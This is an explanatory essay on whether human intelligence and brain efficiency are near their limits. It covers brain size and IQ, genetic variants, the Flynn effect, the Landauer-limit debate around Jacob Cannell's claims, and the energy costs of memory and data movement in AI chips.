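*Three Promising Directions in the Study of Intelligence With Genetic Methods*, a review by Lee and Morris (2025), describes a test whose results fit this prediction. All 24 of the genetic variants most strongly linked to brain volume shifted IQ in the same direction as volume. Of 243 variants linked to IQ, only 62 per cent shifted volume in the same direction as IQ, not far above the 50 per cent expected by chance. Lee and Morris conclude that brain volume probably affects intelligence, but they add that the pattern weakens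 when larger studies bring in more variants. They suggest that volume may be a proxy for the real cause, possibly the number of neurons in certain regions.

*Brain surface area and cognitive ability may influence each other* (Hedrih, 2026) reports an analysis of 11,289 UK Biobank participants by Chun-Ju Chou and colleagues. The area of the cortex accounted for about 2.4 per cent of the differences in cognitive scores. Genetic evidence suggested that a larger cortex raises ability and that higher ability also enlarges the cortex.

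If the link between brain size and ability is even partly causal, a slightly larger brain would still add some ability at the present human size. That fits Laughlin's diminishing returns and counts against the claim that returns have reached zero.

### Do better connections or faster cells go with higher scores?

Evidence for other features of the brain has held up less well. In 2009, Martijn van den Heuvel's group found that people with shorter paths between brain regions had higher IQs, but the study included 19 people. The group scanned them at rest, treated two points in the brain as linked if their activity rose and fell together, and measured a path's length as the number of links between two points. *Investigating robust associations between functional connectivity based on graph theory* also reports that IQ had no significant correlation with how tightly neighbouring points clustered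 together.

In 2018 Johann Kruschwitz and colleagues repeated the test with 1,096 people and found no link between IQ and the efficiency of the whole network. *A graph representation of functional diversity of brain regions* cites this result and argues that the connections of one network, in the frontal and parietal lobes, are a better place to look. The original sample of 19 people was too small. At that size, only a correlation above about 0.46 is statistically significant, so if the true correlation is about 0.2, a study can reach significance only by overestimating it. The 2009 result on working memory, from 29 volunteers, has the same weakness.

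In *Brain Anatomical Network and Intelligence*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2009) mapped the bundles of axons in 79 young adults and found that the network was more efficient in the high-IQ group than in the average-IQ group. Kruschwitz's result does not contradict this, since it concerns patterns of activity. But Li and Liu's sample was small; reliably detecting a correlation of 0.2 takes nearly 200 people.

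Large samples can mislead too. *Patterns of brain-wide associations reflect socioeconomics* (Marek, 2026) related 649 facts about 9- and 10-year-olds to the thickness of their cortex and the connections between its regions. The strongest associations were with the wealth and opportunities of the child's neighbourhood. The pattern for IQ closely resembled the one for neighbourhood, and was weaker after adjustment for neighbourhood. Statistical models trained only on children from better-off areas could not predict IQ. The study did not test brain volume, whose link with scores survived Nave and colleagues' adjustment for neighbourhood deprivation.

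The only evidence about individual cells comes from healthy cortex that surgeons had to remove to reach diseased tissue deep in the temporal lobe. Goriounova, Heyer and colleagues (2018), in *Large and fast human pyramidal neurons associate with intelligence*, studied such tissue from a few dozen patients who had taken IQ tests. Patients with higher scores had neurons with longer, more branched dendrites and spikes that stayed fast when the cells fired repeatedly. In simulations, larger dendrites sped up the start of each spike, which let a cell follow rapid changes in its input more precisely.

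A 2022 study from the same Amsterdam laboratory found a similar link in the left temporal lobe. Independent replication is hard because few hospitals collect both living tissue and test scores. *What single neurons can tell us*, a commentary on the 2018 paper, notes that differences between neurons explain only a minority of the variation in IQ. It also suggests that richer dendrites make the cortex thicker and thinking faster. But in the Biobank analysis that Hedrih describes, higher scores went with thinner cortex in parts of the frontal and temporal lobes once the researchers allowed for overall thickness.

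No single part of the cortex is strongly associated with general intelligence. *Brain maps of general cognitive functioning* combined data on 38,379 adults, and the associations between brain structure and general cognitive functioning ranged only from −0.12 to 0.17 across the cortex. When Cox and colleagues combined several measures of gray and white matter, they could account for 5.4 per cent of the differences in general intelligence in middle age and 13.6 per cent in older people.

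Most of the difference between high and low scorers on intelligence tests comes from things that brain scanners don't detect. Part of it is noise in the tests, and part is probably the fine detail of how neurons connect and what a person has learned. The calculations that place humans near a limit are about brain volume, wiring length and signal speed, which seem to explain little of why one person outperforms another.

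### What do exceptional people show?

Since the 1830s, researchers in Europe and Russia have collected the brains of famous scientists and artists. *Genes, Cells and Brain Areas of Intelligence* reports that early attempts to find the source of their talent revealed little. Brain weight didn't explain their talent. The Russian novelist Ivan Turgenev's brain weighed about 2,000 grams, while that of Anatole France, who won the Nobel Prize in Literature, weighed about 1,000.

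Albert Einstein's brain weighed 1,230 grams when he died at 76. In 1999 Sandra Witelson and colleagues compared it with the brains of 35 other men, which averaged about 1,400 grams. They reported that part of Einstein's parietal lobes, a region involved in spatial reasoning, was about 15 per cent wider than usual. But any brain will look unusual on some measure if researchers check enough measures, so one brain is weak evidence that this width contributed to his intelligence.

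John von Neumann, a Hungarian-American mathematician, helped to found game theory, gave quantum mechanics a rigorous mathematical basis and described the design that most computers still follow. The Nobel Prize-winning physicist Hans Bethe wondered whether a brain like von Neumann's might belong to a species superior to man. As far as anyone knows, von Neumann's brain had the usual kinds of cells and used about 20 watts, like other human brains. The typical human brain is therefore a long way below what the same kinds of cells can do with the same power.

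His example does not show that anyone could do better, because we cannot tell from the record alone whether the best performer so far is close to the limit or far below it.

IQ scores can't show whether human intelligence is near a ceiling. An IQ of 160 is four standard deviations above the mean, which about one person in 32,000 reaches. Publishers calibrate a typical adult test on roughly 2,000 people, so they usually have nobody at that level to compare with. They also convert raw results to IQs by rank, so that the scores follow a bell curve. If the ability of the best people bunched up just below a ceiling, this conversion would spread out their scores and hide the ceiling. For the same reason, the step from 145 to 160 may not represent the same gain in ability as the step from 100 to 115.

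Achievements are a better check. The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, an American project that began in 1971, has followed people who scored in about the top 1 per cent in mathematics at around 13. Decades later, those who had scored in the top quarter of this group had earned more doctorates and patents than those in the bottom quarter, so ability still matters at that level.

### Could favourable gene variants add up to someone smarter than any past human?

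Stephen Hsu, a physicist at Michigan State University, argued in a 2014 essay that human intelligence has room to increase. *The distance between genotype and human intelligence is long* estimates that 50 to 80 per cent of the variation in IQ is associated with genetic differences, spread over a very large number of variants with tiny effects. Hsu supposed there are about 10,000 such variants.

We can treat each genetic variant as a fair coin that lands heads if a person gets the better version. With 10,000 coins, the average person has 5,000 heads, and the standard deviation is √(10,000 × ½ × ½), or 50. Someone with 10,000 heads would be 100 standard deviations above average. About 100 billion people have ever lived, and the luckiest would probably have had only about 5,335 heads, so nearly all of the possible range would be unexplored.

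Hsu did not take 100 standard deviations literally, since an IQ above 1,000 has no clear meaning, but he was confident that such a person would be far more intelligent than anyone who has ever lived. The figure also depends on the better version of each variant being no more common than the worse one. If 90 per cent of people's copies are already the better version, the average person has 9,000 of 10,000 possible better copies, the standard deviation is 30, and the maximum is 33 standard deviations above average.

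One objection is that the effects may stop adding up. For example, ability in standard deviations might be *x* − *x*²/20, where *x* is the sum of the effects of a person's variants. At *x* = 2, ability would be 1.8, so the curve is almost straight among ordinary people, and converting scores to a bell curve would hide most of the bend. Yet ability would peak at *x* = 10, only 5 standard deviations above average. Data from living people cannot rule out a curve like this, because nobody has a sum anywhere near 10.

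Farm animals show that adding up the effects of many genetic variants can push a trait well beyond its original range. In 2014 Martin Zuidhof and colleagues raised chickens from a 1957 breeding line and a 2005 line on the same feed, and at eight weeks the modern birds weighed more than four times as much. The modern birds are also prone to leg and heart problems, which illustrates a second objection, that one variant usually affects several traits. Some helpful variants may have stayed uncommon because they reduced the number of surviving offspring. In a 2018 study of about 270,000 people, Jeanne Savage and colleagues found that variants linked to higher intelligence test scores tended to go with a lower risk of schizophrenia but a higher chance of autism.

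The third problem is knowing which variants to choose. A polygenic score adds up a person's variants, weighting each by how strongly it is linked with test scores. In 2018 the best scores accounted for only about 5 per cent of the differences in intelligence. Newer ones do better but still leave most of the variation unexplained. Many of the variants in a score have no effect of their own but sit near others that do, so editing them would achieve nothing.

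Polygenic scores also predict differences between siblings less well than differences between strangers, because they partly reflect the family a person grew up in. Lee and Morris cite a study in which the effect within families was about 80 per cent of the effect in the whole population. At that ratio, a score that predicted a gap of 10 IQ points between two strangers would predict about 8 between siblings. *Polygenic Score Prediction Within and Between Sibling Pairs for Intelligence* reports a larger drop, attributing about half of the predictive power to differences between families. The drop was smaller for height and body mass index.

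The effects of genes on IQ also change with age. *The link between genes and kids' IQ shifts as they grow up* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study that followed thousands of British children from age 4 to 16. The link between IQ and common variants tied to education grew stronger with age, particularly among high scorers, while the link between rare damaging variants and low IQ grew weaker. *The distance between genotype and human intelligence is long* argues that interactions between genes and surroundings complicate IQ far more than they complicate height.

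These objections weaken the figure of 100 standard deviations much more than the claim that someone could surpass von Neumann. In the coin example, a person 10 standard deviations above average would need only 5,500 heads, 165 more than the luckiest person so far. The effects would have to keep adding up, and the side effects would have to stay tolerable, only slightly beyond the observed range. That seems plausible, but nobody has tested it.

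### Do very high scorers have more illness?

If the human brain were near a limit, the most intelligent people might show signs of strain, such as more mental illness. A 2018 survey by Ruth Karpinski and colleagues of 3,715 members of American Mensa, a society for people with high IQs, found reported rates of mood and anxiety disorders well above the national average. But people choose to join Mensa, and those who feel out of place elsewhere may be more likely to do so.

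In 2023 Camille Williams and colleagues studied people in UK Biobank, who had not volunteered because of their intelligence. Those at least two standard deviations above average in intelligence had less general anxiety and post-traumatic stress than people of average ability. They were no more likely to have the other mental disorders studied, but they had more allergies. Ian Deary and colleagues followed about 65,000 Scots born in 1936 and found that those with higher scores on an intelligence test at age 11 were less likely to die of heart disease, stroke and several other causes by age 79.

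However, a study of more than 700,000 Swedes by James MacCabe and colleagues (2010) found that teenagers with excellent school grades were almost four times as likely as those with average grades to be hospitalised later with bipolar disorder. The disorder is uncommon, so the extra risk to any one pupil was small.

High scorers are generally healthier than other people, partly because they have better jobs and safer habits. The evidence gives no sign that brains begin to fail near the top of the present range, but it cannot show what would happen above that range, where the chickens developed problems.

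### What does the twentieth-century rise in test scores show?

Average scores on the same tests rose through most of the twentieth century, a trend known as the Flynn effect after James Flynn, a political scientist who documented it in the 1980s. In 2015 Pietschnig and Martin Voracek combined results from almost 4 million people in 31 countries and found an average gain of 2.8 IQ points a decade. At that rate, someone who scored 100 in 1930 would score about 80 by the standards of 2000.

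The Flynn effect, the rise in average IQ scores from one generation to the next, is too fast for genetic change to explain, so its causes must lie in schooling, nutrition, health and other parts of the environment. Larger brains explain only a little of the rise. Among participants in a long-running heart study in Framingham, Massachusetts, Charles DeCarli and colleagues (2024) found that the space inside the skull averaged 1,234 cubic centimetres for people born in the 1930s and 1,321 for those born in the 1970s. By Nave and colleagues' estimate, the extra 87 cubic centimetres would add about 2 IQ points, while the Flynn effect over the same four decades would add about 11.

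The rise in test scores may overstate the gain in intelligence. It was largest on puzzles with abstract shapes and smaller on vocabulary and general knowledge, and Flynn himself thought people had mainly become more used to abstract and hypothetical questions. The rise has also stopped or reversed in some countries. Bernt Bratsberg and Ole Rogeberg (2018) found that the scores of Norwegian conscripts rose for men born up to the mid-1970s and fell for those born later. Both trends appeared between brothers, so a shift in which families had more children could not explain them.

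Still, the average person in 1930 clearly could have scored higher on these tests with a different upbringing. High scorers improved over time too. In 2011 Jonathan Wai and Martha Putallaz examined three decades of tests taken by American pupils in the top 5 per cent and found that their mathematics scores had risen at about the same rate as everyone else's. That would be surprising if the best pupils of the 1980s had already been close to a limit set by their neurons.

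## How far is the brain from the thermodynamic limit on computation?

Some people claim that brains compute about as energy-efficiently as physics allows. Estimates of the brain's distance from that limit range from almost nothing to a factor of 100 million, mostly because people disagree about what synapses compute and about the least energy that could do the same work. The claim is about energy use, and people can score higher on intelligence tests without any change in how efficiently their neurons use energy.

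### Why erasing a bit releases heat

Erasing a bit means setting it to 0, whatever its previous value. Entropy measures how many states a system might be in, and erasure reduces the bit's possible states from two to one, so the bit's entropy falls. Total entropy cannot fall, so the surroundings must gain at least as much entropy as the bit loses, which they do by absorbing heat. In Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel, Spring 2020* (2020), Riedel, a physicist at NTT Research, describes temperature as the exchange rate between energy and entropy.

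Erasing one bit of information releases at least *kT* ln 2 of heat, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the absolute temperature. Rolf Landauer worked out this minimum, called the Landauer limit, in 1961. At body temperature it is about 3 × 10^-21 joules, or 0.02 electronvolts (an electronvolt is the energy an electron gains by crossing one volt). The heat is so small that physicists first measured it only in 2012. They used a laser to hold a tiny bead in one of two wells and tracked it as it flipped between them, as Johnston reported in *Wiping data will cost you energy* (2012).

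Other operations lose information too. An AND gate takes two bits and outputs 1 only if both are 1. If all four pairs of inputs are equally likely and the gate keeps only its output, the entropy falls from 2 bits to 0.81, so the gate must release at least 1.19 *kT* ln 2 of heat.

This heat is not always wasted. Condon, Doty and colleagues (2026), in *The Thermodynamic Complexity of Circuits*, give the example of a single particle in a cylinder, which stands for 1 in the top half and 0 in the bottom half. Pushing a piston down to the middle sets the bit to 0. If the piston moves slowly enough, letting the particle push it back returns all the work, but if it moves quickly, some of the work can't be recovered. In modern computers, this loss far exceeds the Landauer limit.

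### Dividing the brain's power by its synaptic events

Synapses in a human brain handle perhaps 10^14 to 10^15 incoming spikes a second. If the brain uses 10 watts, each of these synaptic events takes 10^-14 to 10^-13 joules, or about 3 million to 30 million times the Landauer limit. *More than MACs* (2025) assumes 20 watts and an average firing rate of 0.7 spikes a second, and gets 3.5 to 35 trillion synaptic operations per joule, which puts each operation at 10 million to 100 million times the limit.

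*Energy Limits to the Computational Power of the Human Brain* (Merkle, 1989) made an early estimate of the brain's computing rate from the energy that spikes use. When a spike jumps one millimetre along a myelinated axon, from one gap in the myelin to the next, recharging that stretch of membrane takes about 5 × 10^-15 joules, so a 10-watt brain could make at most 2 × 10^15 such jumps a second. Merkle reckoned that a signal passes about one synapse per millimetre and concluded that the brain performs between 10^13 and 10^16 operations a second. Each jump uses about 1.7 million times the energy of the Landauer limit, which Merkle did not mention.

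Cannell's *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* quotes an estimate by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI risk, that the brain is about half a million times less efficient than the thermodynamic limit. Yudkowsky based this on the thousands of ions that neurons have to pump back across each stretch of membrane after a spike. He took the inefficiency as evidence that a machine could think as well as a person on far less energy.

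Counting more operations makes the brain look much more efficient, which explains Ma and Guo's figure of 79 per cent. *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025) bases that figure on a model that performs 6.24 × 10^18 operations a second, each erasing 128 bits. Spread over 400 trillion synapses, that is about 16,000 high-precision calculations per synapse per second, although a typical synapse receives only about one spike in that time. The result describes the model's capacity, and nothing suggests that real synapses do so much work.

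### Cannell's case for a higher minimum

In *Brain Efficiency*, Cannell argues that the realistic minimum energy per bit is far above the Landauer limit, partly because bits have to be reliable. Random molecular motion flips a bit with a probability that falls exponentially with the energy separating its two states. At 0.02 electronvolts the bit is wrong almost half the time, and at 0.1 electronvolts about one time in a hundred. Computers perform so many operations that they need about 1 electronvolt per bit, roughly 50 times the limit.

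A synapse also does more than flip a bit. Cannell treats each synaptic event as a multiplication of the incoming signal by the synapse's strength. The number of ions that cross the synapse represents the result. If *N* ions cross, the number typically varies by about √*N*, so distinguishing 2^*b* levels takes roughly 2^(2*b*) ions. For 8 bits, or 256 levels, Cannell estimates about 100,000 ions. These would use about 6,000 electronvolts, or 10^-15 joules, per event, which comes to 0.1 to 1 watt for all the brain's synapses.

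Cannell adds the energy lost in wires. He models a wire as a chain of tiles, each about a nanometre long. Each tile copies the bit from the one before and then erases it. This uses about 100 femtojoules per bit per millimetre at 1 volt (a femtojoule is 10^-15 joules), and about 10 femtojoules at 0.1 volts with heavy error correction. At these rates, a million kilometres of axons and dendrites carrying 10 bits a second would use 0.1 to 1 watt.

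Together, the synapses and wires need at least 0.2 to 2 watts, compared with the 10 watts Cannell thinks the brain uses. He concludes that the brain is within about a factor of ten of the limit for its size. A smaller brain could be more efficient because its wires would be shorter, but Cannell thinks heat makes shrinking difficult. An object with the brain's power and surface area that lost heat only by radiation would reach about 90 °C, and one a tenth as wide with the same power would reach about 900 °C.

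In 2023 Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel announced a prize for checking these claims, in *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency*. One commenter objected that brains and computer chips lose heat mainly through contact with blood or a coolant, so the radiation formula does not predict their temperature. Cannell agreed that both need active cooling and said his figures described an uncooled device. A smaller brain would need better cooling, but the calculation does not show that it would overheat.

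### Does a reliable bit have to waste its energy?

DaemonicSigil's *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* agrees that a reliable bit needs a high energy barrier between its two states. But a machine can recover much of the energy it uses to raise the barrier. To erase the bit, it can lower the barrier, slowly raise the energy of the 1 state until the bit has moved to 0, and then restore the barrier. In principle, only about *kT* ln 2 has to end up as heat.

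In a follow-up post, *time and energy costs to erase a bit*, DaemonicSigil modelled this slow procedure and found that it could erase a bit very reliably with energy on the order of *kT*. Cannell objected, quoting Mike Frank, a leading researcher on reversible computing, who said that any reliable irreversible device at room temperature must dissipate about 1 electronvolt per operation.

Frank later joined the discussion and explained that he had been describing conventional computers, which erase a bit by throwing away its signal energy. More complicated procedures could in theory get closer to the limit, but they take longer, and most analyses leave out the energy needed to run the controls. The factor of 50 therefore applies to conventional designs, and engineers would have to analyse a specific device to find out how far they could reduce it.

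### Does moving a bit take energy?

Thermodynamics sets no minimum energy for moving a bit, because moving it does not erase it. DaemonicSigil gives the example of a hard drive drifting through space, which carries its data any distance without using energy. The energy that set it moving can in principle be recovered when it stops.

Steven Byrnes, who has a doctorate in physics, explains why wires in computers use so much energy in *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses*. A signal of about 0.7 millivolts would stand out clearly from the noise in a wire, but ordinary transistors need about 500 millivolts to switch reliably, so chips use the higher voltage for both. The energy lost in charging a wire rises with the square of the voltage, so the wires lose about 500,000 times as much as they need to. Low-voltage switches or tiny voltage converters could avoid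 this in principle, but Byrnes doubts that manufacturers could easily put billions of them on a chip.

Ege Erdil, another participant, suggested testing Cannell's model on a real cable, although he doubted that a cable would beat it. Byrnes worked through the case of a 30-metre Ethernet cable carrying 40 gigabits a second. Cannell had said he would change his mind if a conventional wire clearly used less than 2 femtojoules per bit per millimetre. At that rate the cable would lose

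(2 × 10^-15) × 30,000 × (4 × 10^10) = 2.4 watts.

Byrnes reads the specifications as allowing at most 1 volt across 75 ohms on each of the cable's four pairs of wires, so the total power going in is at most 4 × 1²/75, or about 0.05 watts. A cable cannot lose more power than it receives, so its loss must be at least 45 times smaller than 2.4 watts.

*Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* reproduces a similar calculation by a commenter called spxtr, for a 100-metre coaxial cable that receives 1 watt and loses about 0.9 watts of it. At the maximum rate its noise allows, 160 gigabits a second, the cable would lose about 0.05 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, 200 times less than Cannell's lower figure for wires. Both results are calculated from standard engineering formulas for well-understood equipment, not measured.

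Cannell answered that such cables are far thicker than the nanometre-scale wires he was considering, and that the equipment at each end uses energy too. He regretted calling his limit "fundamental" and said he meant a trade-off in which wires can save energy by being larger or slower. The brain already makes this trade-off. Merkle estimated that a spike in a myelinated axon uses about 5 femtojoules per millimetre, half of Cannell's lower figure, although Merkle deliberately assumed a small axon and left out some of the energy a spike uses.

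Cannell still sees it as evidence for his model that its estimates come close to the energy use of real chips. Byrnes thinks this is a coincidence, because the ordinary formula for charging a wire to 0.5 volts gives a similar number.

### How much work does a synapse do?

Cannell's estimate depends heavily on treating a synapse as an 8-bit multiplier that works by counting ions. DaemonicSigil points out that a machine could multiply digitally instead. Multiplying two 8-bit numbers and discarding them erases 16 bits, which takes at least 0.32 electronvolts, compared with 6,000 in Cannell's estimate. Cannell replied that this leaves out the circuits that do the multiplying and the memory that stores the synapse's strength. He estimated that a digital circuit with all the functions of a synapse would need 10,000 to 100,000 transistors or more, each using at least 1 electronvolt per operation.

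The table compares several possible minimum energies for one synaptic event with the 10^-14 to 10^-13 joules the brain uses. The 5-bit row divides Cannell's 8-bit estimate by 64, because three fewer bits of precision need 1/64 as many ions.

| Least work that could replace a synaptic event | Electronvolts | Brain's energy use as a multiple |
|---|---|---|
| Erasing one bit at the Landauer limit | 0.02 | 3 million to 30 million |
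| Erasing the 16 input bits of an 8-bit multiplication | 0.32 | 200,000 to 2 million |
| Discarding one reliable bit | 1 | 60,000 to 600,000 |
| Multiplying at 5 bits with ions | 90 | 700 to 7,000 |
| Multiplying at 8 bits with ions | 6,000 | 10 to 100 |

Cannell cites measurements that put the average precision of synapses in the hippocampus, a region important for memory, at about 5 bits. He argues that a minority of more precise synapses accounts for most of the average energy use, because each extra bit takes four times as many ions. This is reasonable, but his result then depends on how many synapses reach 8 bits, which his post does not establish.

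Yudkowsky asked why a single synaptic event should need about 10,000 neurotransmitter molecules and thousands of ions, all of which the cells later have to pump back. Cannell answered that the large number of ions makes the synapse's multiplication precise. This explains why a synapse that represents values by numbers of ions needs so many, but not why every machine doing the same job would have to represent values by numbers of particles.

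Tkachenko (2025), in *Thermodynamic cost of inference and learning in physical neural networks*, analysed an idealised machine whose layers behave as if joined by springs, so that when the input changes, the rest of the network settles into the answer. If the input changes slowly, the machine loses no energy. At its fastest reliable speed, it loses about *kT* per input change for each unit in the widest layer, however many connections feed that unit. A layer with as many units as the brain has neurons, changing its input 100 times a second, would therefore lose energy at a rate of about 4 × 10^-8 watts.

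Neurons do not work this way, and nobody has built such a machine at anything like that size, so the figure is only an illustration. But the analysis is good evidence that physics sets no minimum energy for multiplying at each connection. Tkachenko does calculate a minimum for storing the connections, a few *kT* to write each one during learning, however slowly the machine runs.

Another commenter on the prize announcement questioned whether counting synaptic events measures the brain's useful work. Simulating the particles in a container of gas might take 10^15 operations a second, but the gas does not perform those operations. Similarly, simulating the brain might take a multiplication for every synaptic event, while a better-designed system might think equally well with fewer.

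### Can a computer avoid erasing bits?

The Landauer limit applies only to operations that lose information. A gate that keeps its two inputs and stores the answer in a third bit loses nothing, so the machine can run it backwards. In 1973 Charles Bennett showed that any computation can work this way if the machine records each step. After copying out the answer, the machine runs the computation in reverse, which clears the record without losing information. Reversible computing is based on this method and could in principle use far less energy than kT ln 2 per operation.

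Saving energy this way takes time and memory. The machine drifts randomly back and forth between steps when nothing pushes it forward, so a computation of *t* steps takes roughly *t*² moves. A small push at each step speeds it up but uses energy. In Bennett's first scheme, the record also grows with the length of the computation. Later schemes need less memory, and Riedel told Open Philanthropy that one of them takes at worst two to three times as long as an ordinary computation.

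David Wolpert of the Santa Fe Institute doubts that reversible computing would save any energy. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert, January 24, 2020* (2020), he argues that reusing the machine requires erasing everything it stored, including the input. Riedel thinks this matters little, because most interesting computations use far more intermediate memory than input and output. Running the computation backwards clears the intermediate record, so Riedel's argument seems stronger for a long calculation on a small amount of data, but Wolpert's is stronger for a system like the brain, which takes in a constant stream of sights and sounds and has to discard most of it.

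Recent work by Condon and colleagues, including Wolpert, also shows that faster circuits can lose more energy. They studied circuits that apply AND to *n* random bits. A circuit that combines the bits in pairs, then the results in pairs, and so on, finishes quickly, but its unrecoverable loss grows in proportion to *n*. One that handles the bits one after another takes much longer, but its loss stays below a fixed amount however large *n* is. Real machines have other losses too. *The Thermodynamic Costs of Simple Linear Regression* (2026) describes the mismatch cost, which arises when the mix of inputs a device receives differs from the mix for which it wastes the least energy.

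Reversible hardware exists only in early forms. *Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation* (2025) concludes that such machines could in principle lose almost no energy, but that practical limitations always add losses. Cannell accepts the theory but doubts that reversible computers will be practical soon, partly because errors build up in a machine that never erases anything.

### Which version of the claim survives?

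Erdil, DaemonicSigil and Byrnes each won $150 in the 2023 contest. Gietelink Oldenziel, the judge and a self-described layman, rewarded new technical arguments and did not rule on who was right. He had been very sympathetic to Cannell's view, but the debate made him much more sceptical, and he called the tile model of wires "likely invalid".

Cannell narrowed his claim during the debate. He said he had meant limits on conventional, irreversible computers, the kind people know how to build, and agreed that he should have said so more consistently. In his contest summary, he says that the brain makes good trade-offs between size, speed, heat and energy for a practical 10-watt computer. Unlike a thermodynamic limit, this engineering claim could be overturned by a new invention.

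Physicists who have considered the brain think it is far from the Landauer limit. Joseph Carlsmith of Open Philanthropy estimated that 20 watts could power at most about 10^22 bit erasures a second. Riedel accepts that upper bound but expects the brain to do far fewer erasures, since much of its energy keeps cells alive, and he thinks its efficiency is very unlikely to be near the limit. Wolpert also expects neurons to be far from the limit, because they use complicated machinery to send a single bit along an axon, though he says he does not know. He helped calculate that ribosomes, which build proteins in cells, are only about 100 times above the limit, so biology can come fairly close for some tasks.

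Newer reviews agree. *Information thermodynamics* (2024) describes the brain's energy use as much larger than the Landauer minimum, and *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) treats such limits as benchmarks far beyond current hardware.

The brain computes far less efficiently than physics allows, probably by a factor of at least 100,000. It is plausibly much closer to the limit for a conventional machine that has its size and wiring and multiplies with 8-bit precision by counting ions or electrons. Such a machine might use a tenth or a hundredth of the brain's energy, but not a millionth. Lower precision, digital multiplication or thicker wires would each change that estimate, and most of its assumptions would not apply to reversible hardware.

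## Does moving data cost AI chips what it costs brains?

Real chips use far more energy than thermodynamics requires, much of it to move bits between memory and processor or between chips. Brains also use a lot of energy on communication, but they send signals to where their knowledge is already stored, while a conventional AI chip has to move stored knowledge to its processors.

### Where an AI chip uses energy

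A language model consists mainly of weights, which are numbers adjusted during training that determine how strongly one artificial neuron affects another. Large models have hundreds of billions of weights. The model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To write one token, the hardware multiplies numbers representing the text by the weights and adds up the results.

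Most of this work runs on GPUs. A GPU has only tens of megabytes of fast memory on the chip itself, so the model's weights are stored in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips mounted beside the processor. When a model is too big for one GPU, several GPUs each hold part of it and exchange results over links.

Karfakis, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *TokenJoule*, collected energy figures for the A100, an Nvidia GPU from 2020. Vartziotis, Kosteli and colleagues (2026), in *From Tokens to Watt-hours*, give two for its successor, the H100. For links, *VCSEL-based CPO for Scale-Up in A.I. Datacenter* (2026) puts present copper connections at about 5 picojoules per bit over distances up to a metre. (A picojoule is 10^-12 joules, or 1,000 femtojoules.)

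| Step | A100, in picojoules | Newer hardware, in picojoules |
|---|---|---|
| One 16-bit addition or multiplication | 0.70 | 0.52 |
| Reading a bit from memory next to the processors | 1.6 | no figure |
| Reading a bit from the chip's shared memory | 4.7 | no figure |
| Reading a bit from HBM | 13.1 | 11.7 |
| Sending a bit to another GPU | 8 | 5 |

The arithmetic figures are for circuits that only multiply matrices. The A100's more flexible circuits use about 13 picojoules per operation, 18 times as much.

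On an H100, fetching two 16-bit numbers from HBM takes about 720 times as much energy as multiplying them. The gap is wider for simpler arithmetic and ordinary memory. *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) repeats a comparison by the computer architect William Dally, in which adding two 32-bit numbers takes about 20 femtojoules and fetching them from memory takes about 1.3 nanojoules, or roughly 64,000 times as much. In 2014, Mark Horowitz of Stanford reported 100 femtojoules for the addition and 1.3 to 2.6 nanojoules for the fetch on an older generation of chips. The energy needed for addition fell about fivefold between the two comparisons, while the energy needed for fetching hardly improved.

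Published figures for HBM range from about 3 to 13 picojoules per bit, mostly because they cover different parts of the data's path. *Processor Memory Integration* (Wittig, 2026), a set of slides from the chipmaker AMD, gives about 3.5. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) lists a stack of HBM4, the newest generation, at 40 watts for 1,638 gigabytes a second, or 3.1 picojoules per bit. *Understanding the Power Consumption of Modern High Bandwidth Memory* (2026) models HBM4 at 6.2 to 6.7. These three sources count the memory alone. Karfakis and colleagues split the A100's 13.1 picojoules into 4.6 in the memory and 8.5 on the GPU, where the bit has to cross the chip.

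Even inside the memory, moving bits takes most of the energy. *RPU* (2026), a proposal for a new AI processor, estimates that opening a row of memory cells takes 0.18 picojoules per bit and that moving the bit takes another 0.2 picojoules per millimetre, about twice what Cannell's wire model gives at 1 volt. The energy needed to move bits may be why HBM4 improves less than Samsung suggests. Samsung's *Decarbonizing Our Value Chain* advertises 40 per cent better power efficiency than the previous generation, but *Understanding the Power Consumption of Modern High Bandwidth Memory* estimates a saving of 4 to 10 per cent at equal speed, and at most 6 per cent when HBM4 runs at full speed.

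### Reading a trillion weights

Suppose a model has a trillion weights of 8 bits each. Reading them all once moves 8 trillion bits, which takes 32 joules at 4 picojoules per bit, a fair figure for the memory alone. At the H100's 11.7 picojoules per bit, which includes moving the data across the GPU, it takes 93 joules. One multiplication and one addition per weight take about 1 joule in total, or less at 8-bit precision. A machine serving one person would therefore use about 90 times as much energy to fetch the weights as to calculate with them.

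Companies avoid most of this by batching, which means reading each weight once and applying it to many people's requests. If 100 requests share each read, each request's share is 0.93 joules per token (0.32 at the lower figure), about as much as the joule of arithmetic, which requests cannot share. A 500-token reply needs 500 reads, so it uses about 470 joules for its share of the reading and 520 for arithmetic. Many large models use only some of their weights for each token, which lowers both numbers.

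Moving data uses most of the energy in some AI workloads but not in others. *Heterogeneity-Aware Microscaling for Efficient Low-Bit LLM Inference* (2026) attributes 61 to 94 per cent of a simulated AI accelerator's energy use to external memory. Vartziotis and colleagues found that arithmetic took the larger share for most of the models they studied. They assumed that a 24-billion-weight model fetches each weight only once for every ten times it uses it, and they counted six operations per weight, compared with two in the simple calculation above.

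Batching is also limited because every request needs its own working memory and users don't want to wait while a batch fills up. Vellaisamy, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads*, measured the benefit of batching on recent Nvidia GPUs. Processing 16 requests together cut the energy per token by a factor of 6.3 when the prompts were 512 tokens long, but only by a factor of 1.2 when they were about 4,000. A GPU processes all the tokens of a prompt at once, so a long prompt is already a kind of batch, and adding more requests saves little more energy.

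A chip can produce more tokens per joule with memory that uses more energy per bit. Karfakis and colleagues simulated a large model on GPUs with HBM and with GDDR7, which was cheaper and had three times the capacity but used 1.4 times as much energy per bit. When users wanted more than 20 tokens a second each, HBM produced 12 to 15 per cent more tokens per joule. When they accepted slower replies, GDDR7's extra capacity allowed larger batches, and it produced up to 2.3 times as many tokens per joule as HBM.

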